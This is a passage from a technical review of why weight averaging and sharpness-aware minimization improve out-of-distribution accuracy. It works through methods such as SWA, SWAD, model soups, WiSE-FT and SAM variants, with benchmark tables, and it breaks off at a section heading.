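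Augmentation improves accuracy under some shifts, particularly corruption. But it also trains the network on images that resemble the shifted ones, which could improve accuracy regardless of the basin's breadth. These comparisons changed both the training images and the flatness, so they cannot separate the two effects.

### Weight decay and architecture

Weight decay can lower or raise sharpness. In the two-weight network, it penalizes a² + b², which is the largest eigenvalue at a perfect fit, so it favours the flattest solution. In a network with normalization layers, halving the weights just before them leaves the output unchanged but quadruples the curvature with respect to those weights. By shrinking these weights, weight decay can make the network look sharper by ordinary measures.

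In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mason-Williams and colleagues, weight decay alone made networks sharper even by measures that correct for scale, so a change of scale does not fully explain the increase. It also did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' vision transformers, more weight decay went with better accuracy on shifted images, but sharpness did not reflect that improvement. Neither result supports the idea that weight decay helps by broadening the basin.

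Comparing breadth across architectures is harder because each architecture has its own loss surface. The edge of stability suggests that in full-batch training, the final value of the largest eigenvalue depends more on the learning rate than on the architecture. Yoo and Yoon repeated their CIFAR-100 tests with three other convolutional architectures, but they measured error and not breadth. AugMix reduced error on corrupted images by 14 to 18 percentage points in all three.

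### Large learning rates on new domains

Raising the learning rate to find flatter minima isn't enough to improve domain generalization. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the learning rate of ordinary training on PACS tenfold, from 0.00005 to 0.0005, lowered average accuracy on unseen domains from 82.95% to 75.40%. As the learning rate rose, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell, which means the network was in a flatter region, but the training loss increased. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that computes a constant function, which is perfectly flat but cannot classify anything.

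Their solution adapts a method called Lookahead, which keeps two sets of weights. The fast weights start from the slow ones and take k ordinary steps at the large learning rate. The slow weights then move a fraction α of the way towards the point the fast weights have reached:

new slow weights = (1 − α) × old slow weights + α × fast weights

With the default settings of k = 15 and α = 0.05, the fast weights can jump around without converging, while the slow weights follow only 5% of each excursion. If the fast weights' end points were scattered independently around a minimum, the slow weights would have only about 2.6% of the end points' variance. Zhang and colleagues calculate that interpolation raises the curvature limit only slightly with these settings, from 2/η to about 2.22/η, so the method should keep most of the large learning rate's bias toward flat regions.

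| Training on PACS | Accuracy on unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 82.95 |
| Ten times larger | 75.40 |
| Ordinary learning rate, interpolation with α = 0.05 | 82.16 |
| Ordinary learning rate, interpolation with α = 0.5 | 84.68 |
| Ten times larger, interpolation with α = 0.05 | 88.10 |

The combination did much better than either part alone. Starting with the large learning rate and later reducing it reached at most 81.49%, so large steps early in training do not explain the gain.

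Lookahead averaged 67.1% accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets, compared with 63.3% in the published ERM results and 64.2% when Zhang and colleagues reran ERM. Training took about 35 minutes instead of 32. For a network trained on video-game images to label every pixel of a street scene, Lookahead also raised the average score on three sets of real scenes from 27.4% to 39.6%.

The Lookahead network was flatter too, with a largest eigenvalue of 51 compared with 188 for ERM. The curvature limit for plain gradient descent cannot explain this value, because that limit is 4,000 at η = 0.0005. The fast weights used Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by an estimate of the recent size of its gradient. If that estimate stayed at 0.01 for a weight, its effective learning rate would be 0.05 and its curvature limit would be 40. The same learning rate can therefore imply very different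 limits on breadth under different optimizers.

Lower curvature doesn't explain the accuracy gains well either. A network trained with SAM had an even lower largest eigenvalue, 38, but SAM's average DomainBed accuracy was only 64.5%. SWAD, which averages weights collected during training, reached 66.9% with a largest eigenvalue of 106. Zhang and colleagues accept that a low largest eigenvalue may not be the only explanation. Lookahead's slow weights are a running average of many end points reached by its fast weights, so some of its gain may come from averaging rather than from the large learning rate or the resulting flatness.

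## Why does averaging weights help out of distribution?

Weight averaging uses the mean of several sets of trained weights as the final model. It usually improves accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data, and it also produces flatter solutions. The evidence favors the explanation that averaging improves accuracy by canceling errors the individual models do not share. In broadly pretrained networks, averaging may also restore useful features that fine-tuning damaged. Flatness is probably not the main reason for the improvement, because other ways of flattening the minimum help much less.

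### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). In several experiments, they trained a network normally for about 75% of the usual epochs. They then held the learning rate fairly high, saved the weights after every epoch, and used the mean of the saved weights as the final model. In other experiments, the learning rate fell and jumped back up in cycles, and they saved the weights at the end of each cycle.

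The main extra cost is keeping a running mean:

new mean = (n × old mean + latest weights) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of sets of weights already in the mean. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network using stored statistics, also need one more pass through the data to compute statistics for the averaged weights.

A simplified model of late training explains why the mean of several sets of weights might be better than any of them. Suppose each set is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. With a million weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, almost every draw lies at a distance of about 10 from the minimum. The mean of 25 independent draws typically lies at a distance of 2. If the loss is quadratic around the minimum, the mean's excess loss (its loss above the minimum) is on average 1/25 of a single draw's.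 Real checkpoints (saved sets of weights) resemble those saved just before and after them, so averaging them helps less.

Plots of a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this explanation. The weights that SGD visited lay near the edge of a low-loss region, and their mean, the SWA solution, lay closer to the middle. The mean had a slightly higher training loss than an ordinarily trained network but a lower test error, because the training and test surfaces were offset. Along ten random directions, the weights could move further from the SWA solution than from the ordinary one before the error rose by a given amount. Both solutions lie in the same basin, as Izmailov and colleagues stress, so SWA moves the weights towards the middle of that basin rather than finding a broader one.

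With the same number of epochs, SWA raised this network's test accuracy from 78.5% to 79.8%. When a wider ResNet was trained at a constant learning rate for 300 epochs, the individual networks late in training scored about 65%, but the mean of their weights scored 81.7%. Ordinary training, with a falling learning rate and 200 epochs, reached 80.8%. Averaging thus seems to have some of the same effect as lowering the learning rate, a possibility that *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) also raises.

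### SWAD: when to start and stop averaging

SWA usually averages fewer than ten sets of weights, which Cha and colleagues considered too few for a network with 23 million weights. Domain generalization creates a further difficulty, because networks can overfit small datasets such as PACS and VLCS within a few epochs, and a late average then includes overfitted weights. Their method, Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely (SWAD), addresses both problems:

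1. Train a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights on the known domains at a constant learning rate, and monitor the loss on held-out images from those domains.
2. Start averaging at the first point where the validation loss is the lowest of three consecutive readings that begin there.
3. Add the weights from every iteration to the running mean.
4. Stop at the first point where six consecutive readings all exceed the starting loss multiplied by a tolerance, which is 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets.

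For example, if the readings begin 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.21, averaging starts at the 0.20 reading. With a tolerance of 1.3, it ends when six readings in a row are above 0.26. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen domains.

| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, rerun by Cha and colleagues | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 70.6 |
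| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 |

The often-quoted gain of 3.6 points, from 63.3% to 66.9%, overstates the benefit of SWAD. Cha and colleagues' own ERM runs averaged 64.2%, so SWAD's gain over them is 2.7 points. They trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of the usual 5,000, which alone raised ERM by 3.1 points there and accounts for about 0.6 of the 0.9 points between the two ERM averages. A gain of 2.7 points is still large on a benchmark where CORAL, the best specialised method in their main comparison, averaged 64.5%. CORAL makes the features from different domains statistically similar, and combining it with SWAD gave 67.3%.

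They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These accuracies are averages over PACS and VLCS.

| Averaging method | Accuracy on unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed window late in training, every 100 iterations | 81.6 |
| Fixed window late in training, every iteration | 81.7 |
| SWAD's start and stop, every 100 iterations | 82.2 |
| SWAD's start, every iteration, no early stop | 82.4 |
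| Full SWAD | 83.0 |

Averaging at every iteration added only 0.1 points with a fixed window, but 0.8 points when SWAD chose where to start and stop averaging. Stopping the averaging early made no difference on PACS and added 1.3 points on VLCS. Much of SWAD's advantage over SWA therefore comes from choosing which part of training to average, and this could help by avoiding overfitted weights rather than by finding flatter ones.

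SWAD also helped in tests of models trained on ImageNet, which has no separate domains. In the table, corruption error is measured relative to a reference classifier, and lower is better. The background challenge places objects on misleading backgrounds.

| Test | ERM | SWA | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 76.5 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-C corruption error | 57.6 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
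| Background challenge accuracy (%) | 8.7 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | 36.7 | 37.5 | 38.8 |

The gains on the shifted sets are larger than the 0.5 points on ordinary images, but the network still fails on about 88% of the images with misleading backgrounds.

### Does flatness explain the gain?

Cha and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatness. On PACS, they measured the average rise in loss at increasing distances from the trained weights and found that SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ERM, SWA and SAM. They also checked whether SWAD did better on unseen domains only because it learned the known ones better. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another, raised accuracy on known PACS domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on unseen domains from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD reached 97.7% on known domains and 87.1% on unseen ones. Better accuracy on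 known domains therefore does not automatically carry over to new ones, though this rules out only one alternative to flatness.

A harder test of the flatness explanation is to make the solution even flatter. SAM trains for flatness directly, so adding it to SWAD should help if flatness is the cause. Instead, it lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the weights along a run less varied, so averaging them helps less. But the drop was uneven across datasets. About two thirds of it came from TerraIncognita, where SAM also did worse than ERM without averaging, and on DomainNet SWAD scored 46.5% with or without SAM. Cha and colleagues also didn't search for the best settings for the combination.

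Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the explanation more directly. They trained on three OfficeHome domains, tested on the fourth (art), and measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian. SAM made the network about as flat as a simple moving average of the weights did, on both the training domains and the unseen one, but the moving average was more accurate on art. Combining the two methods gave a flatter network than either alone, but a less accurate one than the moving average alone.

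They found the same pattern when they averaged weights from 20 separate runs. SAM raised the accuracy of a single network on art from 62.9% to 63.5%, but it lowered the accuracy of the averaged network from 67.3% to 66.7%. Checkpoints from a SAM run also shared more of their mistakes, as the conjecture about reduced variety predicts.

These differences are small, and the detailed flatness measurements cover only one unseen domain. Rescaling the weights also changes the trace, so a better measure might rank the networks differently. The master's thesis *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation* (Xu, 2023) provides some contrary evidence, reporting that combining weight averaging with SAM improved out-of-distribution accuracy on digits, VLCS and PACS. But if flatness were the main reason averaging helps, SAM should have improved accuracy much more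 than it did on DomainBed.

### Errors that cancel

The alternative explanation is based on ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Averaging the models' weights instead gives nearly the same result when the weights are close together. Suppose a model's output is w², and two training runs give w = 0.9 and w = 1.1. Their outputs are 0.81 and 1.21, which average to 1.01. Averaging the weights gives w = 1 and an output of 1, which is only 0.01 lower, even though the two models' outputs differ by 0.40.

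In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, consecutive networks from one training run gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images, while the network with averaged weights agreed with the ensemble of those networks on 95.3%. The advantage of averaging weights is that the final model runs only once per input, while an ensemble of 20 networks needs 20 runs.

Ramé and colleagues use this similarity to split up the expected squared error of a network that averages M sets of weights:

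expected error = bias² + variance / M + ((M − 1) / M) × covariance + O(Δ²)

The bias is the difference between the correct output and the average output over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much the output changes from run to run, and the covariance measures how much two runs err in the same direction. All three are averaged over inputs from the new domain. Δ is the largest distance between any one model's weights and the averaged weights, so the last term is small if the models are close together.

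A made-up example shows how much correlation matters. Suppose the correct output for a sketch is 1, and different training runs output 0.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.09, so a single model has an expected squared error of 0.13. If the models are close enough to ignore the last term, averaging gives these errors:

| Correlation between models' outputs | One model | Mean of 10 models | Mean of very many models |
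|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.130 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.057 | 0.049 |

Averaging ten weakly correlated models removes more than half of the error. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging even an unlimited number of models removes only about 7% of the error. Averaging does not reduce the bias of 0.04.

Averaging may help more in a new domain because there is more variance to remove. Ramé and colleagues analyse an idealized, very wide network, whose predictions vary more from run to run when an input is less similar to the training examples. In the simplest case, with one training example and an input whose similarity to it is s, between 0 and 1, the variance is 1 − s². This is 0.19 for s = 0.9 and 0.99 for s = 0.1. For larger training sets, their formula assumes that the training examples are almost unrelated to one another. Hundreds of pictures of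 the same class don't fit that assumption well, so the formula is more useful for intuition than for prediction.

The decomposition also implies that averaging should fail when all the models share a bias. If they all use grass to recognise cows, their average does too, and it will make mistakes on cows at a beach. Ramé and colleagues tested this on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label reverses at test time, and averaging did not solve the problem. They expect averaging to work when the shift is in how the inputs look, as it mostly is in the five DomainBed datasets.

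### Averaging separate runs

If shared errors limit the benefit, averaging models from separate runs should help more than averaging checkpoints from one run. Ramé and colleagues built Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) on this idea. They fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 many times with moderately different learning rates, weight decay and dropout, then averaged the weights. On the art domain of OfficeHome, models from different runs shared fewer mistakes, and their averages gradually overtook single-run averages as the number of models grew.

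The models cannot be too different, though. When the training settings were extreme or the final layers started from different weights, the averaged network could do worse than the individual networks. Such networks may lie in separate low-loss regions, with higher loss between them. Averaging therefore requires the networks to lie in a connected low-loss region, even if flatness isn't what improves the accuracy.

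The table compares average accuracy, in per cent, on the five DomainBed datasets. For the last column, the researchers trained the final layer alone (linear probing) before fine-tuning the whole network.

| Method | Random final layer | Linear probing first |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Moving average of one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Mean weights of 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Mean weights of 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |
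| Mean predictions of 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |

The best result, 68.0%, is 1.1 points above SWAD, but linear probing accounts for much of that difference. With the same starting procedure, averaging across runs beats a moving average of one run by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Most of the improvement over ERM comes from averaging within one run, where the models are most alike. This fits the idea that averaging removes noise, and suggests that diversity between runs contributes a smaller share of the gain.

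In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to CLIP. They averaged the fine-tuned versions that Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested for sharpness, using two methods. A uniform soup is the mean of all the models. For a greedy soup, they ranked the models by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images and tried adding them one at a time, keeping each only if the accuracy of the mean did not fall. The final greedy soup contained five models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the shifted column averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and two other sets of photographs.

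| Model | Shifted test sets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 47.83 | 80.38 |
| Second-best single model on ImageNet | 43.87 | 79.89 |
| Uniform soup | 51.45 | 79.97 |
| Greedy soup | 50.75 | 81.03 |
| Ensemble of predictions | 50.77 | 81.19 |

The two best single models differ by only 0.5 points on ImageNet but by 4 points on the shifted sets, so averaging has a lot of run-to-run variation to remove. Averaging these models helped even though Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the flatter ones tended to do worse on shifted images.

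The shape of the loss still affects how well a soup works. For a soup halfway between two models, Wortsman and colleagues derive the approximation

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ⅛ × (disagreement − curvature along the line)

The curvature is the second derivative of the loss of the soup (the weight-averaged model) along the straight line from one model to the other. The disagreement term is large when the two models' logits differ and the soup's predictions are uncertain. Upward curvature favours the soup because the two models then lie on opposite sides of a valley in the loss, with the soup between them. The soup would not have this advantage if the loss were constant along the line. The approximation matched the measured differences well, except for models fine-tuned with a high learning rate.

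### Returning towards the pretrained model

Averaging fine-tuned models also moves the weights back towards the pretrained model. If five models each lie at a distance of 1 from the pretrained weights, in directions at right angles to one another, their mean lies at a distance of 0.45. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, the distance is 0.77. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models helped more when the angle between their directions was larger. They interpret a larger angle as a sign of less correlated solutions, but it also puts the mean closer to the pretrained weights. Their results alone do not separate the effect of less correlated solutions from that of being closer to the pretrained weights.

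Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had already used the pretrained model as one of the ingredients. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes it and then interpolates between the two sets of weights:

final weights = (1 − α) × pretrained weights + α × fine-tuned weights

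They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. This gave the following percentage accuracies for a large CLIP model.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Halfway between them | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally gave a model that was more accurate than either of them on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Keeping pretrained features is a natural explanation for why the averaged model recovered the lost accuracy, but it doesn't by itself explain why that model beat the pretrained one on the shifted sets.

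Averaging a pretrained model's weights with a fine-tuned model's may also help because the two models make different errors, which can cancel. Wortsman and colleagues examined the simpler case in which fine-tuning changes only the final layer, so averaging weights is exactly the same as averaging logits. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, while the pretrained model was more confident on the shifted sets. If the pretrained model scores "lemon" 4 logits above "tennis ball" for a sketch, and the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 logit above "lemon", their average scores "lemon" 1.5 logits higher. The averaged model's prediction can therefore match that of whichever model is more reliable on each kind of image, without any information about where the image came from.

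Penalizing the distance from CLIP's weights during fine-tuning also keeps the network close to CLIP, but neither this penalty nor changes to other settings, such as the learning rate, matched the best combinations of ordinary and shifted accuracy that interpolation produced. An exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence, did match them. Closeness to the pretrained weights therefore doesn't seem to be enough on its own. The networks in the DomainBed tests also started from pretrained weights, so part of the benefit of averaging there may have the same origin.

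### Larger models and language

The gains were smaller for a much stronger image model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-G, a vision transformer pretrained on about three billion images, 58 times. The greedy soup scored 85.0% on the shifted sets, compared with 84.4% for the single model that did best on held-out images. The single models already used moving averages of their own weights, so the 0.6-point difference is the gain from also averaging across runs.

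The same researchers tested greedy soups of two pretrained text models, BERT and T5, on four classification tasks, and scores rose by 0 to 0.8 points. A later paper, *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, reports large training speedups on both image and language tasks from Latest Weight Averaging, a 2022 method by Kaddour that averages the most recent checkpoints in a moving window. Neither result shows that averaging helps language models with unfamiliar text, because the BERT and T5 scores come from ordinary validation data and faster training is a separate benefit from robustness.

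## What does training directly for flatness gain out of distribution?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to have low loss at nearby weights as well as at its current ones. It often reduces errors on ordinary test data, but its gains on new domains are small. In two comparisons on the five DomainBed datasets, SAM raised average accuracy by 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from side effects of how SAM updates the weights, such as better learning of features that ordinary training neglects.

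### How a SAM update works

Foret and colleagues introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights w. SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimize over w: maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ)

This quantity is the training loss plus worst-case sharpness. Searching the whole neighbourhood at every update would take far too long, so SAM takes a single step uphill and treats the point it reaches as the worst one nearby:

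1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples at w.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to w and subtract the learning rate times the second gradient.

Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles training time. In *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 5,000 updates took an average of 1,614 seconds with Adam and 3,326 seconds with SAM.

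The procedure makes two approximations. It treats the loss as a straight slope when it looks for the worst point, and it ignores the fact that changing w also changes the uphill direction. For a small ρ, the second gradient is approximately

g + ρHg/‖g‖

where H is the Hessian. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses this expansion to study how SAM learns features early in training. The added term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM behaves roughly as if it penalized the steepness of the loss as well as its height.

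Training directly for flatness works well on ordinary test sets. Foret and colleagues used it to reduce the error of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%.

### Flatness without a change of function

The table shows one update of the two-weight network without its ReLU, f(x) = abx, starting from a = 2 and b = 0.6, with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. With one training point, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)².

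| | Gradient descent | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Point where the gradient is taken | (2, 0.6) | (2.029, 0.696) |
| Gradient | (0.120, 0.400) | (0.286, 0.835) |
| New weights | (1.988, 0.560) | (1.971, 0.517) |
| Fall in a² − b², from 3.64 | 0.0015 | 0.0205 |

The uphill step reaches a loss of 0.0847, just below 0.0848, the highest loss within 0.1 of the starting weights.

The last row matters because a² − b² determines how sharp the final minimum is, and gradient descent with extremely small steps leaves it unchanged. Training from (2, 0.6) then ends near (1.97, 0.51), where the largest eigenvalue is 4.15. Under SAM, the difference shrinks by a fraction

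2ρ|e′| / √(a² + b²)

per unit of training time (ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1), where e′ is the error ab − 1 at the uphill point. This is 3.9% at the start. As the weights approach a perfect fit, e′ does not approach zero, because the uphill point is always a distance ρ away. The difference therefore keeps shrinking by about 2ρ², or 2%, per unit of time, and the weights drift along the valley towards (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is 2.

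SAM has halved the curvature, but the network computes f(x) = x at both minima, so the extra flatness doesn't improve accuracy on any input. SAM can improve out-of-distribution accuracy only if it leads a larger network to learn a different function.

Adaptive SAM, which Kwon and colleagues based on adaptive sharpness, avoids this wasted movement. It scales each weight's uphill step to the size of that weight, so at (2, 0.6) it raises both weights by 7.1%. With very small updates, this keeps a² − b² constant, which is correct because adaptive sharpness is the same all along the valley.

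### Results on new domains

Cha and colleagues tested SAM while they developed SWAD. In a separate experiment on PACS, SAM raised accuracy on held-out images from the known domains from 96.6% to 97.4%, a statistically significant gain. The gain did not carry over to unseen domains, where SAM scored 85.5% and ERM scored 85.3%, a difference that was not significant.

The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen domains for all five DomainBed datasets. ERM here means training with Adam, the benchmark's default optimizer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues designed FAD to find even flatter minima than SAM does.

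| Dataset | ERM, Cha and colleagues | SAM, Cha and colleagues | ERM, Zhang, Xu and colleagues | SAM, Zhang, Xu and colleagues | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| OfficeHome | 67.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8 | 43.3 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 | 44.3 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
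| Average | 64.2 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 |

Cha and colleagues compare SAM's 64.5% with the published ERM average of 63.3%, a gain of 1.2 points. Compared with their own ERM runs, which averaged 64.2%, the gain is 0.3 points.

TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animals photographed at different sites, accounts for much of the disagreement. SAM scored 4.5 points below ERM there in one comparison and 1.3 points above it in the other. The two ERM runs also differ by 3.4 points on this dataset, so neither result reliably shows whether SAM helps or harms there. On the other four datasets, SAM scored higher than ERM in both comparisons, by an average of 1.5 and 0.7 points. That looks like a small but real gain, although the ERM figures for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome are identical in the two papers and may not be independent measurements.

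Switching from Adam to AdaBelief, an optimizer with no explicit preference for flat minima, gained almost as much as switching to SAM. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added a sixth dataset, NICO++, whose domains are surroundings such as grass, water and autumn scenery. Across all six datasets, Adam averaged 65.6%, AdaBelief 66.2% and SAM 66.4%.

The extra computing time SAM needs could also be used in other ways. On four of the datasets, Adam averaged 76.2% after about 3,050 seconds and 77.3% after about 4,480 seconds, while SAM averaged 77.1% after about 3,330 seconds and 77.6% after about 6,510 seconds. For the same training time, SAM's advantage could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about a percentage point.

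### A stronger flatness penalty

FAD is better evidence for flatness than SAM is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that SAM's straight-line approximation weakens its penalty on sharp minima, and they add a second penalty to make up for it:

α × worst-case sharpness + (1 − α) × ρ × (steepest slope within ρ)

At the bottom of a quadratic valley with largest eigenvalue λ, worst-case sharpness is ½ρ²λ and the slope term is ρ²λ, so both penalize the same eigenvalue. Estimating the two terms takes four gradients per update. Using FAD on only 10% of the updates and SGD on the rest reduces the average to about 1.3, and this combination still beat SAM and took less time.

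FAD's accuracy averaged 67.6% over the six datasets, 2.0 points above Adam's. The gain was 4.0 points on PACS and averaged 1.6 on the others. On PACS, FAD also had the smallest Hessian trace and maximum eigenvalue of the six optimizers measured, so the flattest solutions were the most accurate. But those measurements cover only one choice of training domains, and rescaling the weights changes both the trace and the eigenvalue. In the earlier Lookahead experiments on learning rates, however, SAM's solution was flatter but less accurate.

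Adding FAD to SWAD raised average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets from 65.3% to 66.5%. In experiments by Cha and colleagues, SWAD alone reached 66.9%, and adding SAM lowered the average. The two groups' SWAD baselines therefore differ by 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the 1.2 points gained by adding FAD.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in a new domain. Like the bounds discussed earlier, it includes a term for the difference between the training and test data, and they acknowledge that training cannot reduce this term without knowledge of the test data.

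### Eight variants on four small datasets

Schapiro and Zhao report much larger gains. They compared Adam with eight versions of SAM on small networks, each trained on one domain and tested on another:

- Rotated MNIST turns the handwritten digits by 60 degrees.
- Color-shifted MNIST adds 1 to every pixel value, which moves the range from 0–1 to 1–2.
- Covertype asks for the type of forest from 54 measurements of a location. The training locations are those nearest to water and the test locations those farthest away.
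- Portraits asks for the gender of students in American high school photographs. The training photographs are the oldest, from 1905 onwards, and the test photographs are the most recent.

The table gives accuracy in the new domain, in per cent.

| Optimizer | What differs from SAM | Rotated MNIST | Color-shifted MNIST | Covertype | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No uphill step | 25.3 | 85.0 | 69.8 | 86.4 |
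| SAM | – | 26.1 | 93.9 | 72.3 | 87.8 |
| Adaptive SAM | Scales the step to each weight's size | 26.1 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 87.2 |
| FisherSAM | Scales the step by estimated Fisher information | 27.2 | 96.5 | 73.1 | 88.7 |
| K-SAM | Uses only the K examples with the highest loss | 26.0 | 95.4 | 70.1 | 87.7 |
| LookSAM | Computes the second gradient only on some updates | 25.8 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 88.1 |
| FriendlySAM | Removes the part of the step shared by all batches | 26.8 | 95.6 | 73.6 | 90.8 |
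| ESAM | Perturbs random weights and uses selected examples | 25.8 | 95.7 | 72.4 | 88.3 |
| NoSAM | Perturbs only the normalization layers | 24.8 | 95.3 | 72.5 | 87.7 |

According to the paper, SAM outperforms Adam by 4.76% on average. This figure is the mean relative increase in accuracy across the four datasets. In percentage points, the average gain is 3.4, and about two thirds of it comes from color-shifted MNIST. The gain on the other three datasets averages 1.6 points. The paper's larger figure of 8.01% uses the test results to pick the best variant for each dataset, which nobody could do in advance.

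The comparison is also confounded by the learning rate, which was 0.01 for the SAM runs, with Adam as the base optimizer, and 0.001 for Adam alone. A tenfold change in learning rate can by itself alter both flatness and out-of-distribution accuracy. On color-shifted MNIST, all eight variants beat Adam by 8.7 to 11.6 points, regardless of how they chose the perturbation, as one would expect if their shared learning rate produced much of the gain.

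NoSAM gives another reason for doubt. It perturbs only the weights of the normalization layers, a small part of the network, yet it averaged 70.1% over the four datasets, compared with 70.0% for SAM and 66.6% for Adam. Even if the gains don't come from the learning rate, they apparently don't require penalizing sharpness in most of the weights.

The difference between the two MNIST tests fits the argument that equates input changes with weight changes. The color shift corresponds to changing only the first layer's biases, while the rotation corresponds to a weight change far larger than the small ones SAM protects against. SAM's gain on the rotated digits was 0.8 points, less than the variation between Adam runs.

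Access to intermediate data improved accuracy on Rotated MNIST far more than the choice of optimizer did. Gradual domain adaptation through digits at intermediate angles raised Adam's accuracy from 25.3% to 93.8%, and replacing Adam with SAM raised it to 94.5%. Several SAM variants that use less compute did worse than Adam with the same adaptation, including K-SAM at 85.1%.

### SAM compared with averaging

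Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared SAM with stochastic weight averaging (SWA) on 42 tasks involving images, language and graphs. They left out domain generalization because Cha and colleagues had covered it, so their results concern familiar data. The results still help in judging whether flatness explains the gains. The table shows two tasks for which they measured both flatness and performance. The second task is summarizing Python code, scored by F1, which combines the share of correct words found with the share of proposed words that are correct.

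| | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, largest eigenvalue | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100, gain in accuracy (points) | – | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Python code, largest eigenvalue | 16.7 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Python code, gain in F1 (points) | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

On CIFAR-100, flatter solutions were more accurate. On the code task, SAM cut the largest eigenvalue by about a third and SWA left it unchanged, yet SWA improved the score by more than SAM did.

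The two methods also succeeded on different kinds of task. SAM gave the best result in 7 of 10 language experiments, while SWA improved on ordinary training in only one. On graph tasks, SWA beat ordinary training in 10 of 12 experiments, and SAM did so in 4. This suggests that the methods differ in more than how much of one beneficial property they provide.

Plots of the loss between solutions support this. On both tasks in the table, a high-loss barrier separated the SAM solution from the ordinary one, but no such barrier separated the SWA solution from the ordinary one. SAM had therefore led training into a different basin, where, unlike in the two-weight example, the network may well have learned a different function. SAM's final weights were sometimes away from the middle of that basin. On CIFAR-100 they were close to a steep side, and on the code task they were at a saddle point, from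 which the loss falls in some directions.

### Corrupted images and small attacks

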